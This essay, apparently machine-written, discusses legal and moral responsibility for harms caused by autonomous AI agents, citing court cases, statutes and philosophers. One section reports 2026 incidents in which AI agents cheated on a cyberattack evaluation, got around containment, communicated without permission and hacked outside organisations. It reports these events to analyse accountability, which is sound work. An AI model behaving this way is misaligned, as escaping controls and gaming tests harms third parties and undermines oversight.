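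The phrase "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" is the tribunal's, though the case became famous because it was attributed to Air Canada. In the relevant paragraph, which Low (2024) reproduced in *Re*, an email to a legal mailing list, tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that Air Canada denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. He then used the phrase to describe what this implied, called it "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website. It is unclear how far Air Canada meant to argue that software could be responsible for anything.

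Thompson's *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (2024) reports that the tribunal found Air Canada liable for its own negligent misrepresentation, because the airline owed its chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. The damages were $650.88. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental development, since earlier cases had concerned tools that people had programmed in advance.

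Moffatt is good evidence that a business can't easily avoid responsibility for its chatbot, but it was a weak test of the view. Air Canada offered the tribunal little argument against being responsible, and anyone could have foreseen that a chatbot might misstate a refund policy. A small-claims decision also doesn't bind other courts.

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

The California Legislature has since put a similar answer into law with *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, in force since January 2026. In civil cases, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law's definition of AI covers systems with varying levels of autonomy, so a court doesn't have to decide how autonomous a system was before applying the ban.

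The ban leaves all other defences available. Defendants may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, as well as comparative fault, which means that another person or entity was partly to blame and should bear part of the cost.

These exceptions closely match the concerns the bill's opponents had raised. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version, quotes a joint letter from TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce. The two groups accepted the bill's aim but worried that courts might read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or other parties' fault. The committee replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their case and that defendants could still rebut it. As the committee described it, that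 version contained only the ban, whereas the enacted text lists all three subjects.

How much AB 316 changes is debatable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with the autonomy defence, and its only example of one trying it was Air Canada. One group of supporters stressed that the bill would not make it easier for plaintiffs to prove their case. A sponsor wanted to settle the question in advance, so that victims would not wait through decades of litigation while companies tried the argument. The committee also expected the bill to encourage care in developing and deploying AI.

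The forbidden argument also overlaps with a permitted one. If the bookkeeping company were in California, it could not argue that the agent made the payment on its own. But it could argue that no reasonable firm would have foreseen the payment, which is close to Matthias's claim that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do. The court would then have to examine how the company tested the agent, what warnings it received and what other firms knew. The tracing argument leads to roughly the same conclusion, that a company isn't excused just because its system acted autonomously but may be if the result was truly unforeseeable.

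The company could also argue that the fraudster, the maker or even the client was at fault. It presumably could not assign a share of the fault to the agent, which is neither a person nor a legal entity.

### Agents that left their test environments

The most serious tests of this view so far come from the summer of 2026, when AI companies disclosed that their own agents had got out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems. In these cases the company that made the agents also operated them, so it could not pass responsibility to a separate maker or operator. The remaining question is whether the agents' autonomy excuses the companies.

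OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the largest case. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, and it had given them weaker safeguards than its public products have. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

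Much of this was an attempt to cheat on the test. OpenAI identified four contributing patterns: the agents cheated to get higher scores, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves during the incident. OpenAI also found that an earlier training run had reinforced complex cheating, which may have made the main model more likely to cheat on the test.

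OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". No human told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but people at OpenAI trained the models and chose the tasks, the safeguards and the test environment.

They also had some warning. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent communicating without permission and cases of forbidden internet access. On July 5, after an outage, the security team opened an investigation. It removed some of the agents' access, and the tests resumed. The people leading the response did not know about the agents' communications or understand their significance. The intrusion into Hugging Face followed within days, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that, according to the company's technical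 report, OpenAI had missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

For tracing responsibility, the decision to resume the tests in July matters more than the decision to start them, because by July somebody at OpenAI had seen evidence that the isolation was failing. It is harder to say which individual is to blame, since one group had the information and another was responsible for the response. But a company can control whether warnings reach the people who need them, so this looks more like a case where the organisation should have known than one where it could not have known.

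The other companies also mentioned problems with how people had set up the tests. About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had entered three organisations' systems, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, adds that Anthropic reviewed whether its models could reach the internet from test environments that should have been sealed off. Meta attributed its incident to a "misconfiguration", and Google made a similar disclosure.

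Hugging Face did not immediately sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish records of what the agents had done and to give Hugging Face's community $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed a complaint in San Francisco, dated September 29, over a breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. LASST argued that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents", Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. It wants the court to prevent a repeat, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. The complaint relies on California's computer crime law and cites AB 316 to rule out the defense that the agents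 acted autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

AB 316 may not be enough for LASST, because the part of the computer crime law that LASST cites covers those who "knowingly" access a system, or cause access to it, without permission. Barring OpenAI from blaming its agents doesn't prove that OpenAI knew what they were doing.

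California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a second suit in November, and his complaint closely resembles the tracing argument. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI decided to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and he accuses the company of obstructing his investigation (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times. If Bonta can prove that many escapes, and that OpenAI knew of the earlier ones, the company will find it hard to argue that the later ones were a surprise.

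Both suits are at an early stage. A ruling on AB 316 in LASST's case would show how much the statute adds to existing law. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

Criminal charges seem less likely. Some legal experts told the Associated Press that prosecutors would face a very high burden, because nothing suggests that the companies designed their models to break into other networks. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes. This fits the limit on tracing, which can link a harm to someone's earlier carelessness but can't establish an intention they never had.

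Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at the software company Ivanti, told the Associated Press that someone who keeps a tiger and doesn't lock its cage is responsible for what the tiger does, even if they never wanted it to hurt anyone. That comparison suits these cases. Farrar instead presents the July 2026 Hugging Face incident as a version of the wolf scenario, in which nobody has meaningful control. That seems wrong, because although the agents surprised OpenAI, the company had trained them, was running them on its own infrastructure and began stopping the test runs once it noticed what was happening.

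### The moral crumple zone

An important objection to keeping responsibility with humans is that it may fall on the wrong people. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can absorb the blame, even if that person had little control, protecting the technology and the companies behind it.

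One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel misled the operators into believing it had closed. They made the accident worse and received much of the blame. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft. Many accounts focused on the pilots' errors, but the pilots had little practice flying by hand at high altitude because automation normally did it.

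The death of Elaine Herzberg fits the pattern too, since the safety driver received a criminal sentence and Uber did not.

The bookkeeping company could do the same to the clerk who rubber-stamps 400 payments a day, pointing to her approval when one turns out to be fraudulent. Careless tracing would help the company, because she did approve the payment.

Applied more carefully, this view places responsibility on her managers rather than on her. They decided how many payments she had to review, how long she had for each and whether anyone tested the agent on forgeries. They had the control and knowledge that she lacked. Responsibility can therefore stay with humans without falling on the person closest to the system. The law already works this way in many civil cases. Air Canada, rather than any employee, paid Moffatt, and both suits over the Hugging Face intrusion name OpenAI's corporate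 bodies as defendants.

This protection isn't automatic. AB 316 applies to anyone who "used" an AI system, so if the client sued the clerk personally, she too would lose the autonomy defence and would have to rely on evidence that her employer was at fault. In criminal law, it can be easier to convict one identifiable person than to prove what an organisation knew. Conversely, managers who made a reckless decision may be happy to let the company pay for it. Kiener's idea of taking responsibility could help with both problems. If a named senior manager agrees, before the agent starts work, to answer for what it does, the clerk is less exposed and the manager will find it harder to avoid responsibility.

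Moving responsibility from the clerk to her employer is fair only if the employer had the control that she lacked. A large bank that customises and tests its own agents usually has that control. But suppose the bookkeeping company has six staff and bought its agent from a large AI developer. It chose to run the agent overnight and set the payment limit, but it had no say in how the developer trained the agent and couldn't see the developer's records of earlier mistakes. The company may be in much the same position as its clerk with regard to those mistakes.

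## The view that responsibility should pass from operator to maker

If a small bookkeeping company couldn't have known about its AI agent's earlier mistakes, the developer that kept records of them is the obvious party to hold responsible. Some people generalise from cases like this and think responsibility should follow control, moving from the operator to the maker as the operator's power to prevent a harm falls and the maker's rises.

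A passenger in a driverless taxi can't steer or brake, and hardly anyone would blame her if it hit a cyclist. The firm that designed the driving software decided how the taxi detects cyclists and how much room it gives them. It seems fair that the firm should be held responsible for the crash, even though the passenger chose to use its product.

Supporters of this view conclude that autonomy moves responsibility between humans and never removes it. The principle that responsibility follows power over an outcome doesn't fully support this conclusion. An operator can lose power over an outcome without anybody else gaining it, and then the principle gives no reason to hold anyone new responsible for the harm. Anyone who wants to shift responsibility to a maker therefore has to show both that the operator's power fell and that the maker's rose.

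### Who could have prevented the harm, and who can pay

The legal scholar Noam Kolt offers a pragmatic version of the principle in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). He thinks that dividing liability mainly by culpability would invite everyone involved to blame the agent's autonomy. Courts could make this worse by naively applying agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, to software. Under agency law, a person's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control she exercises over the agent, so operators could avoid liability simply by failing to control their programs. Kolt quotes another scholar, Matthew Oliver, who warns that this would create "dangerous perverse incentives".

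Kolt would instead look at each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. A court or legislature could ask whether a party had seen safety test results, whether it could change the agent's design or operation, and how much money and technical skill it had. This removes the loophole Oliver describes, because a company that could have supervised its agent had the ability to prevent the harm, even if it left the agent unsupervised.

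The two halves of the test can identify different parties. Suppose the developer advised the six-person bookkeeping company to cap payments at $5,000, and the company raised the cap to $200,000. The company was better placed to prevent the $100,000 loss, but the developer is better able to pay for it. Making the developer pay would compensate the client, but it would also charge the developer for a decision it had advised against and give the company less reason to be careful next time. Requiring the company to carry insurance would probably work better, since the client would get its money and the company's premiums would depend on how it runs the agent.

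Kolt's test concerns only legal liability, so a large firm's payment under it wouldn't show that the firm had behaved badly.

### What changes between Level 2 and Level 3

Legislators have applied the principle furthest in automated driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, gave them some help by sorting driving automation into six levels.

At Level 0 the human does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, but the human must watch the road constantly and be ready to correct it. At Level 3 the car does all the driving in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the human may look away but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car can drive itself only in some places or conditions, but it can stop safely without human help. A Level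 5 car could drive itself anywhere a person could.

The important change for responsibility comes between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the driver has to notice a stopped lorry ahead, while at Level 3 the car's designers have to make sure that the car detects it, even if the two cars steer and brake equally well. This satisfies both halves of the principle, because the driver has less power to prevent a crash once she is allowed to look away, and the maker has more because it has built a system to watch the road.

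The levels are engineering categories and don't allocate liability. They also describe what a maker designed a feature to do, so a driver who falls asleep in a Level 2 car does not make it a Level 3 car.

### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes nearly the same main distinction. Under the Act, a vehicle is travelling autonomously if its equipment is controlling it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. The law treats a car as self-driving only if the government has authorised it and it can drive itself safely and legally.

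A person in the driving position while such a feature is on is called the user-in-charge. She is immune from prosecution for offences arising from how the car drives, so she commits no offence if it runs a red light. She still has other duties, such as insuring the car and keeping it roadworthy. Once the car has asked her to take over and the time allowed has run out, she is responsible for the driving again.

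Each authorised car must also have a company responsible for it, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity. This could be the car's manufacturer or software developer. The company must be of good repute and good financial standing, which resembles the second half of Kolt's test. It must continue to ensure after the sale that the car drives safely and legally. If the car breaks traffic rules, regulators can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The company commits a crime if it withholds safety information from regulators or gives them false information, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

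When responsibility passes from driver to company, it also changes in kind. A human who drives through a red light commits a traffic offence, but when an authorised self-driving car does so, nobody is guilty of that offence and the company faces a regulator instead. This seems a reasonable way to prevent further violations, because a regulator can make the company correct every car with the same fault. It offers less to people who believe that an individual should be convicted for a particular death.

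An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. It requires the insurer to pay the victims when an insured car causes a crash while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the maker or anyone else at fault. Victims therefore don't have to work out who controlled what before they are paid.

Most of this is still a plan. The government aims to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot taxi and bus services coming earlier. Nobody has the immunity until the full system is working. British courts have not yet decided a case about how responsibility is divided between a user-in-charge and the company.

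### California's notices to manufacturers

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because it had no driver. California had already passed a law covering such cases, Assembly Bill 1777, but it didn't take effect until July 2026. Officers can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the manufacturer must report the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice carries no fine, but the department can restrict or suspend the company's permit to put driverless cars on the road.

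"Manufacturer" here includes a company that fits self-driving technology to a car built by someone else, so Waymo receives the notice even though Jaguar built many of its vehicles. Waymo also runs the taxis. The rule therefore makes the company responsible rather than the passenger, but Waymo's case doesn't show who should be responsible when one firm makes the driving system and another operates it.

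### Benavides v. Tesla

A 2019 crash in Florida shows why the principle is harder to apply at Level 2, where driver and maker both have some control. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo at about 62 miles per hour with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him (Insurance Journal, 2026).

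In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, according to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025). Tesla owes its share, about $42.6 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and wasn't a defendant, so he doesn't owe the remaining $86 million or so under the verdict.

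The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had geofencing to stop McGee from using Autopilot on that road, a camera to check that he was watching, and a better braking system to react to hazards outside the lane. Marquette Law School Faculty Blog's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes the lack of geofencing as a failure to restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for.

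Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that McGee alone caused the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla said that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, adds that braking for objects off the road might have made the car stop for hazards that weren't there and be hit from behind. It also warns that such verdicts will discourage companies from adding safety features.

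The worry about false alarms is a good argument against blaming Tesla for its brakes, but a weaker one against blaming it for not geofencing Autopilot, which would only have kept the system off roads it wasn't built for. The plaintiffs would find it harder to show that geofencing would have changed what McGee did. Without Autopilot, he might have left the phone on the floor until he could stop, or he might have reached for it anyway.

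McGee's admission doesn't show that Tesla was powerless to prevent the crash. He could have prevented it by watching the road, and if the jury was right, Tesla could also have prevented it by designing the system differently. At Level 2, the maker can gain a great deal of control while the driver keeps nearly all of hers. In that case, it makes more sense to hold both at fault than to ask which of them responsibility has passed to.

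The exact percentages deserve less weight. Jurors also heard about Tesla's handling of the crash data and about Elon Musk's predictions for self-driving cars, and Tesla says this evidence prejudiced them. And if McGee had been the one suing, being 67% at fault would have left him with nothing under the rules in most states, according to the Marquette Law School Faculty Blog.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in a decision made public in February 2026. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending there. Electrek reports that a Florida bill that would have limited the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

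### Software agents have several people at the controls

A car buyer can't retrain her car's driving system or rewrite its instructions, but companies routinely make similar changes to the software agents they use. In the bookkeeping case, the maker trained the agent. The company wrote its standing instructions, connected it to the bank and set the payment limit, and a clerk may have told it which invoices to process. The agent's tendency to overlook changed bank details might come from its training, but one sentence in the company's instructions might have corrected it.

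Outsiders also have some control over agents. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), Desai and Riedl propose limiting what agents can do partly through APIs, the interfaces programs use to send each other requests. A bank could apply this idea by requiring a person to confirm any large payment to a new account, a safeguard that would not depend on the agent behaving well.

Switching the agent to the overnight arrangement takes away the clerk's chance to stop a payment, but it gives the maker no new power to stop one. The software and the maker's knowledge of it haven't changed. This is the main difference from automated driving, where a car reaches Level 3 only because its maker has built something to replace the driver's attention. The principle therefore doesn't support moving responsibility to the maker just because a deployer has given its agent more autonomy. Unless someone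 else agreed to replace the clerk's supervision, the company has chosen to run the agent without it.

Some operators accept responsibility for their AI systems' mistakes. Desai and Riedl mention a chief executive who used AI tools for customer service. When the software quoted wrong prices, he honoured them, and he kept testing it to prevent further errors.

### Colorado's division of fault

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a rule for dividing fault between developers and deployers for some kinds of harm. It replaces a broader AI law that the state had already postponed, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. The new law covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, housing, lending, insurance and health care. The fault rule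 applies when somebody sues over one of these decisions under the state's anti-discrimination laws.

Suppose an employer uses a program to rank job applicants, and it unlawfully marks down older ones. If the developer sold the program for hiring, a court must divide the fault between developer and employer. If the developer sold it for planning shifts and the employer decided to use it for hiring, the developer isn't liable under this rule. A firm that modifies a general program to make it a hiring tool also counts as a developer.

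The rule sensibly ties responsibility to control, since a developer can test a product for its intended uses but not for every use a customer might invent. Colorado also requires developers to tell deployers about a system's intended uses, known risks and limitations, the kinds of data used to train it, how to monitor it, and any significant updates. This gives deployers some of the knowledge they would need to share responsibility fairly. The six-person bookkeeping company lacked this sort of information, but Colorado's law wouldn't help it because the law doesn't cover decisions to pay a supplier's invoice.

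Contracts could undo any such division. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* suggests that developers and deployers are usually corporations that can negotiate who bears the risk. That is realistic for two large companies, but a firm with six employees generally has to accept the terms it is offered. Colorado voids clauses that shift one side's liability for its own part in discrimination to the other, though both sides can still buy insurance. An exception to this rule protects developers who met their disclosure duties and whose customers used a system in unintended ways.

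Even when fault is divided fairly, the victim may not be fully compensated. Some American states apply joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect full damages from any defendant at fault, even one with a small share. Colorado's law doesn't extend that rule beyond existing law. If a court found the employer 70% at fault and the developer 30%, and the employer then went bankrupt, the applicant might recover only the developer's 30%.

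In Colorado, liability depends on what the developer intended and what each side did wrong, not on how autonomous the system is. The law can cover both a program that makes the final decision and one that only gives a manager a score, and using either is no defence. A court can establish these facts more easily than how much control had passed from one side to the other, and the same test applies equally well to future systems that need less supervision.

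### Handovers

The principle is hard to apply when control passes from the car to the driver. Suppose a Level 3 car prompts a woman who has been reading to take over because of roadworks ahead. She puts her hands on the wheel, and two seconds later the car hits a barrier. She was driving when it crashed, but she had barely looked at the road, and the lane the car had chosen may have left her no way to avoid the barrier.

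A rule based only on who was driving at impact would make a driver responsible even if she had taken over only moments earlier. It would also let a maker escape responsibility for any crash in which the system switched itself off just before impact. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 reduces the problem by giving the user-in-charge a set period in which to respond and by requiring the car to cope safely if she doesn't. If she crashes in the first few seconds after taking over, a court would still have to consider what a careful driver could have done in the position the car left her in.

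Software agents hand over control too, usually by asking for approval. If the bookkeeping agent asks the clerk to approve "$100,000 to regular supplier" and doesn't mention that the supplier's bank details changed yesterday, she can refuse but has no reason to. Whoever designed that message has more influence over the outcome than she does. Depending on the product, that could be the maker or the company. A request for approval should shift responsibility to the person who receives it only if it gives her the information and time she needs to say no.

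### Makers who cannot see how their systems are used

A maker that runs its model on its own servers can often watch for misuse, correct a fault for every customer at once and cut off a customer who ignores warnings. A maker that publishes its model for anyone to download can do none of this after release. Some makers can do only some of it, because customers such as banks and law firms may not let them look at confidential work.

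Makers can prevent some harms without seeing any deployment, though it would be unfair to hold them responsible for a particular deployment as if they had been watching it. If an agent overlooks changed bank details for every customer, testing before release could reveal the fault, and one customer's complaint should prompt the maker to check. The $200,000 payment cap at one small company is different because only the company knew about it. This suggests dividing responsibility by the source of the failure, with makers answering more for faults that recur across customers and deployers for the settings and uses they chose.

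Tying a maker's responsibility to what it knows gives the maker a reason not to find out. Colorado's law exempts a firm whose component ends up in a covered system without its "actual knowledge". This protects a small software supplier that had no idea where its code would go, but it could also reward a larger one for never asking its customers. A standard based on what the firm should have known would avoid this, though firms would have to spend more on finding out, and courts would have to decide how much inquiry is enough. A maker that publishes its model also chooses to give up the ability to track its use, so being unable to intervene later does little to excuse the maker if it could have foreseen a serious danger before release.

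### Operators who chose to give up control

The passenger in the driverless taxi, the sleeping driver in the Level 2 car and the company running its agent overnight have all given up control voluntarily. The passenger has the strongest case for not being held responsible, because another party has taken over watching the road and is equipped to do it. Nobody took over from the sleeping driver, so he remains responsible. The UK's immunity makes the same distinction by applying only to authorised features for which a company is responsible.

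A company can give up control without being careless. If clerks who review payments block more genuine invoices than forged ones, or approve forgeries that a dedicated fraud check would catch, removing the clerks may be the safer choice. The company can give this as its reason if the client asks why nobody was reviewing the payments.

Whether the maker should be responsible for the overnight payment then depends on what it agreed to do. Suppose it sold the agent with a built-in check for changed bank details and told customers that payments under $10,000 needed no human review. A company that stayed under that limit would be relying on the maker's check instead of its clerk's attention, much as a Level 3 driver relies on the car. If the check failed on a forged invoice for $8,000, most of the responsibility should pass to the maker. The company that let the agent pay $100,000 had no such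 assurance from the maker.

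## The view that the machine itself should bear some responsibility

Suppose the bookkeeping company and the maker both took proper care, and the agent still missed a change of bank details that a careful clerk would have noticed. Some people would say the agent bears part of the responsibility for the loss. They might mean that it deserves blame, or that the law should treat it as a party that can own assets and pay damages. Neither claim depends on the other. A company can owe damages for an accident that was nobody's fault, and a thief with no money deserves blame even though suing him would recover nothing.

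### Companies as a precedent

People already hold companies responsible, even though they are non-human agents. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that some AI systems could qualify in the same way. He counts something as an agent if it has beliefs about the world and goals, and can act on both. He uses these words broadly enough to include a firm that studies its market and pursues profit, and a self-driving car.

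List argues for holding companies responsible using the example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company. Yet the responsibility the courts assigned to individuals seemed too small for the disaster, because the law focused on individual guilt and the failure belonged to the whole organisation. List thinks holding the company itself responsible might have closed this gap.

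List doesn't think a responsibility gap alone justifies blaming whatever is available. If a hurricane destroys a town and no human is at fault, the hurricane isn't responsible either. For the same reason, people's willingness to blame AI systems doesn't show that the systems deserve it. List sets three conditions for responsibility: the knowledge and control conditions that apply to people, and the ability to judge whether one's choices are right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements. Well-run companies can meet these conditions through compliance departments and ethics committees, and outsiders can challenge their decisions and get a reasoned answer. List sees no reason in principle why electronic hardware couldn't meet the conditions too, and he doesn't require it to be conscious.

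In 2021, List thought that existing systems didn't meet his conditions. The bookkeeping agent now comes fairly close to meeting those on knowledge and control, since it had the supplier's old bank details on file and could have written to the supplier before paying. The condition on moral judgement is harder to assess. A modern language model can explain why paying a forged invoice would harm the client, but List also requires it to be able to act on such judgements. OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems partly to cheat on a test. That one failure doesn't show that agents can't act on moral judgements, because people also do things they know to be wrong. Tests of whether moral reasons reliably change what an agent does, including in situations unlike those in its training, would provide better evidence.

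### Punishment and understanding

Sparrow would reject List's conditions as too weak, because he thinks we can hold something responsible only if it can suffer punishment. Companies are a difficult case for his view because they can't suffer, yet courts fine them and many people think they deserve the fines.

Sparrow's defenders can reply that a fine affects a company through its people. Shareholders lose money, directors may lose their jobs, and employees may be ashamed. The bookkeeping agent contains no people for a fine to affect. The maker could retrain the agent, but that is closer to repairing a faulty brake than to punishing a driver. Engineers might build an agent that tries to avoid fines, but its makers would decide how strongly it avoided them, and the law could penalise the makers directly.

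Another objection is that a machine can't understand blame. Blaming someone partly means telling her that she did wrong and expecting her to see it. If the client complained, the agent could write a fluent apology, but a sceptic would say it had only produced text that suits a complaint. On List's account, it might be enough for the agent to accept the criticism and act on it. Many agents would fail even this test, because they may have no record of the payment unless somebody saved one to their memory. The same model may also be working for thousands of other customers, so it is unclear whether to blame the model or only this company's copy of it, with its own instructions and records. Better memory and record-keeping could solve these problems, but they wouldn't answer Sparrow's objection.

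The case for blaming present-day agents is therefore weak, though List gives good reasons not to rule it out for future ones. But even if an agent were blameworthy, that would not excuse the people around it. List holds that they remain responsible to the extent that they knowingly operated the system, authorised its use or designed it. And if Kiener is right that responsibility doesn't shrink when more parties share it, the company would be no less responsible.

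List also proposes regulation that would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or a legal representative who takes over its responsibility, is fit to be held responsible. Money or insurance might have to back that responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that a medical system incapable of moral reasoning might still diagnose patients more accurately than doctors. List would allow the use of such a system if somebody else accepted strict liability, but the reply argues that this would unfairly burden people who, by assumption, aren't fully responsible.

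That objection is stronger against blaming those people than against making them pay. A developer that profits from a diagnostic system can insure against its mistakes and include the cost in the price. The reply's more damaging point is that if the developer holds the funds for compensating victims, this is ordinary corporate responsibility, and the machine bears none of it.

### Europe's electronic persons

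The idea of making a machine legally liable gained wide attention when the European Parliament (2017) passed a resolution on robotics. Parliament asked the European Commission to explore several ways of compensating people for damage caused by robots, including compulsory insurance, compensation funds and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The last option was to eventually give the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

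The Parliament was more cautious than this phrase suggests. In the same resolution, it stated that responsibility must lie with a human for the time being. It also proposed that a trainer's responsibility should increase with the robot's autonomy and the length of its training.

In a 2018 open letter, more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics called electronic personhood "nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Euronews, 2018). According to UP Magazine, they argued in part that company law is a poor model for robots because a company has human beings who represent and direct it.

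The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, an independent group that advised the European Commission, raised a more practical objection in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019). It pointed out that a defendant needs assets to pay damages. Under a law that made a self-driving car liable instead of its operator, for example, crash victims would receive money only if somebody insured the car or gave it funds. If the funds were too small, the victims would try to sue whoever benefited from the car. If the funds were as large as existing liability and insurance rules provide, the car's legal personality would be "a mere formality".

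The European Parliament then abandoned the idea. In its resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), it concluded that AI systems don't need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It compared the operator of an AI system to the owner of a car. The resolution passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

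Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020) argued in *Refusing to award legal personality to AI* that the refusal was a mistake. An ordinary person harmed by an AI system may face a chain of developers and deployers in several countries, linked by contracts she has never seen. If the system were a legal person, she would have one identifiable local party to deal with. They answered the worry about human direction by saying that people would run AI systems much as they run companies. They conceded that some businesses might use legal personality to escape liability, and suggested that lawmakers might have to rule it out in those cases.

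### Ships, companies and human beings

In October 2025, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto revived the idea in a more flexible form. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies grant to solve practical problems. Because a society can divide the bundle, it could let people sue an AI system without giving the system a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

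Leibo and colleagues' main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms somebody, there may be no person to sue. They compare the agent to a ship whose owner lives abroad or hides behind shell companies. Under maritime law, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim. They suggest that a court could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software. For this to work, the agent would need a stable identity, such as an entry in a register, so that people could tell which agent had caused the harm.

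In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) read the law on ships differently, arguing that suing an object doesn't make it a person. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), for example, nobody thought the wine was responsible for anything. Such lawsuits let a court decide what happens to property when its owner is absent or unknown. If they are right, the law on ships is a good precedent for seizing an ownerless agent's money but a poor one for making the agent a person.

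Alexander and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of legal person. A company has fictional personhood, which the law creates and can abolish. Human beings have what they call legal identity. The law recognises them as persons because of facts about their nature, such as their dignity, and this recognition brings basic rights, including the right to life and freedom from slavery.

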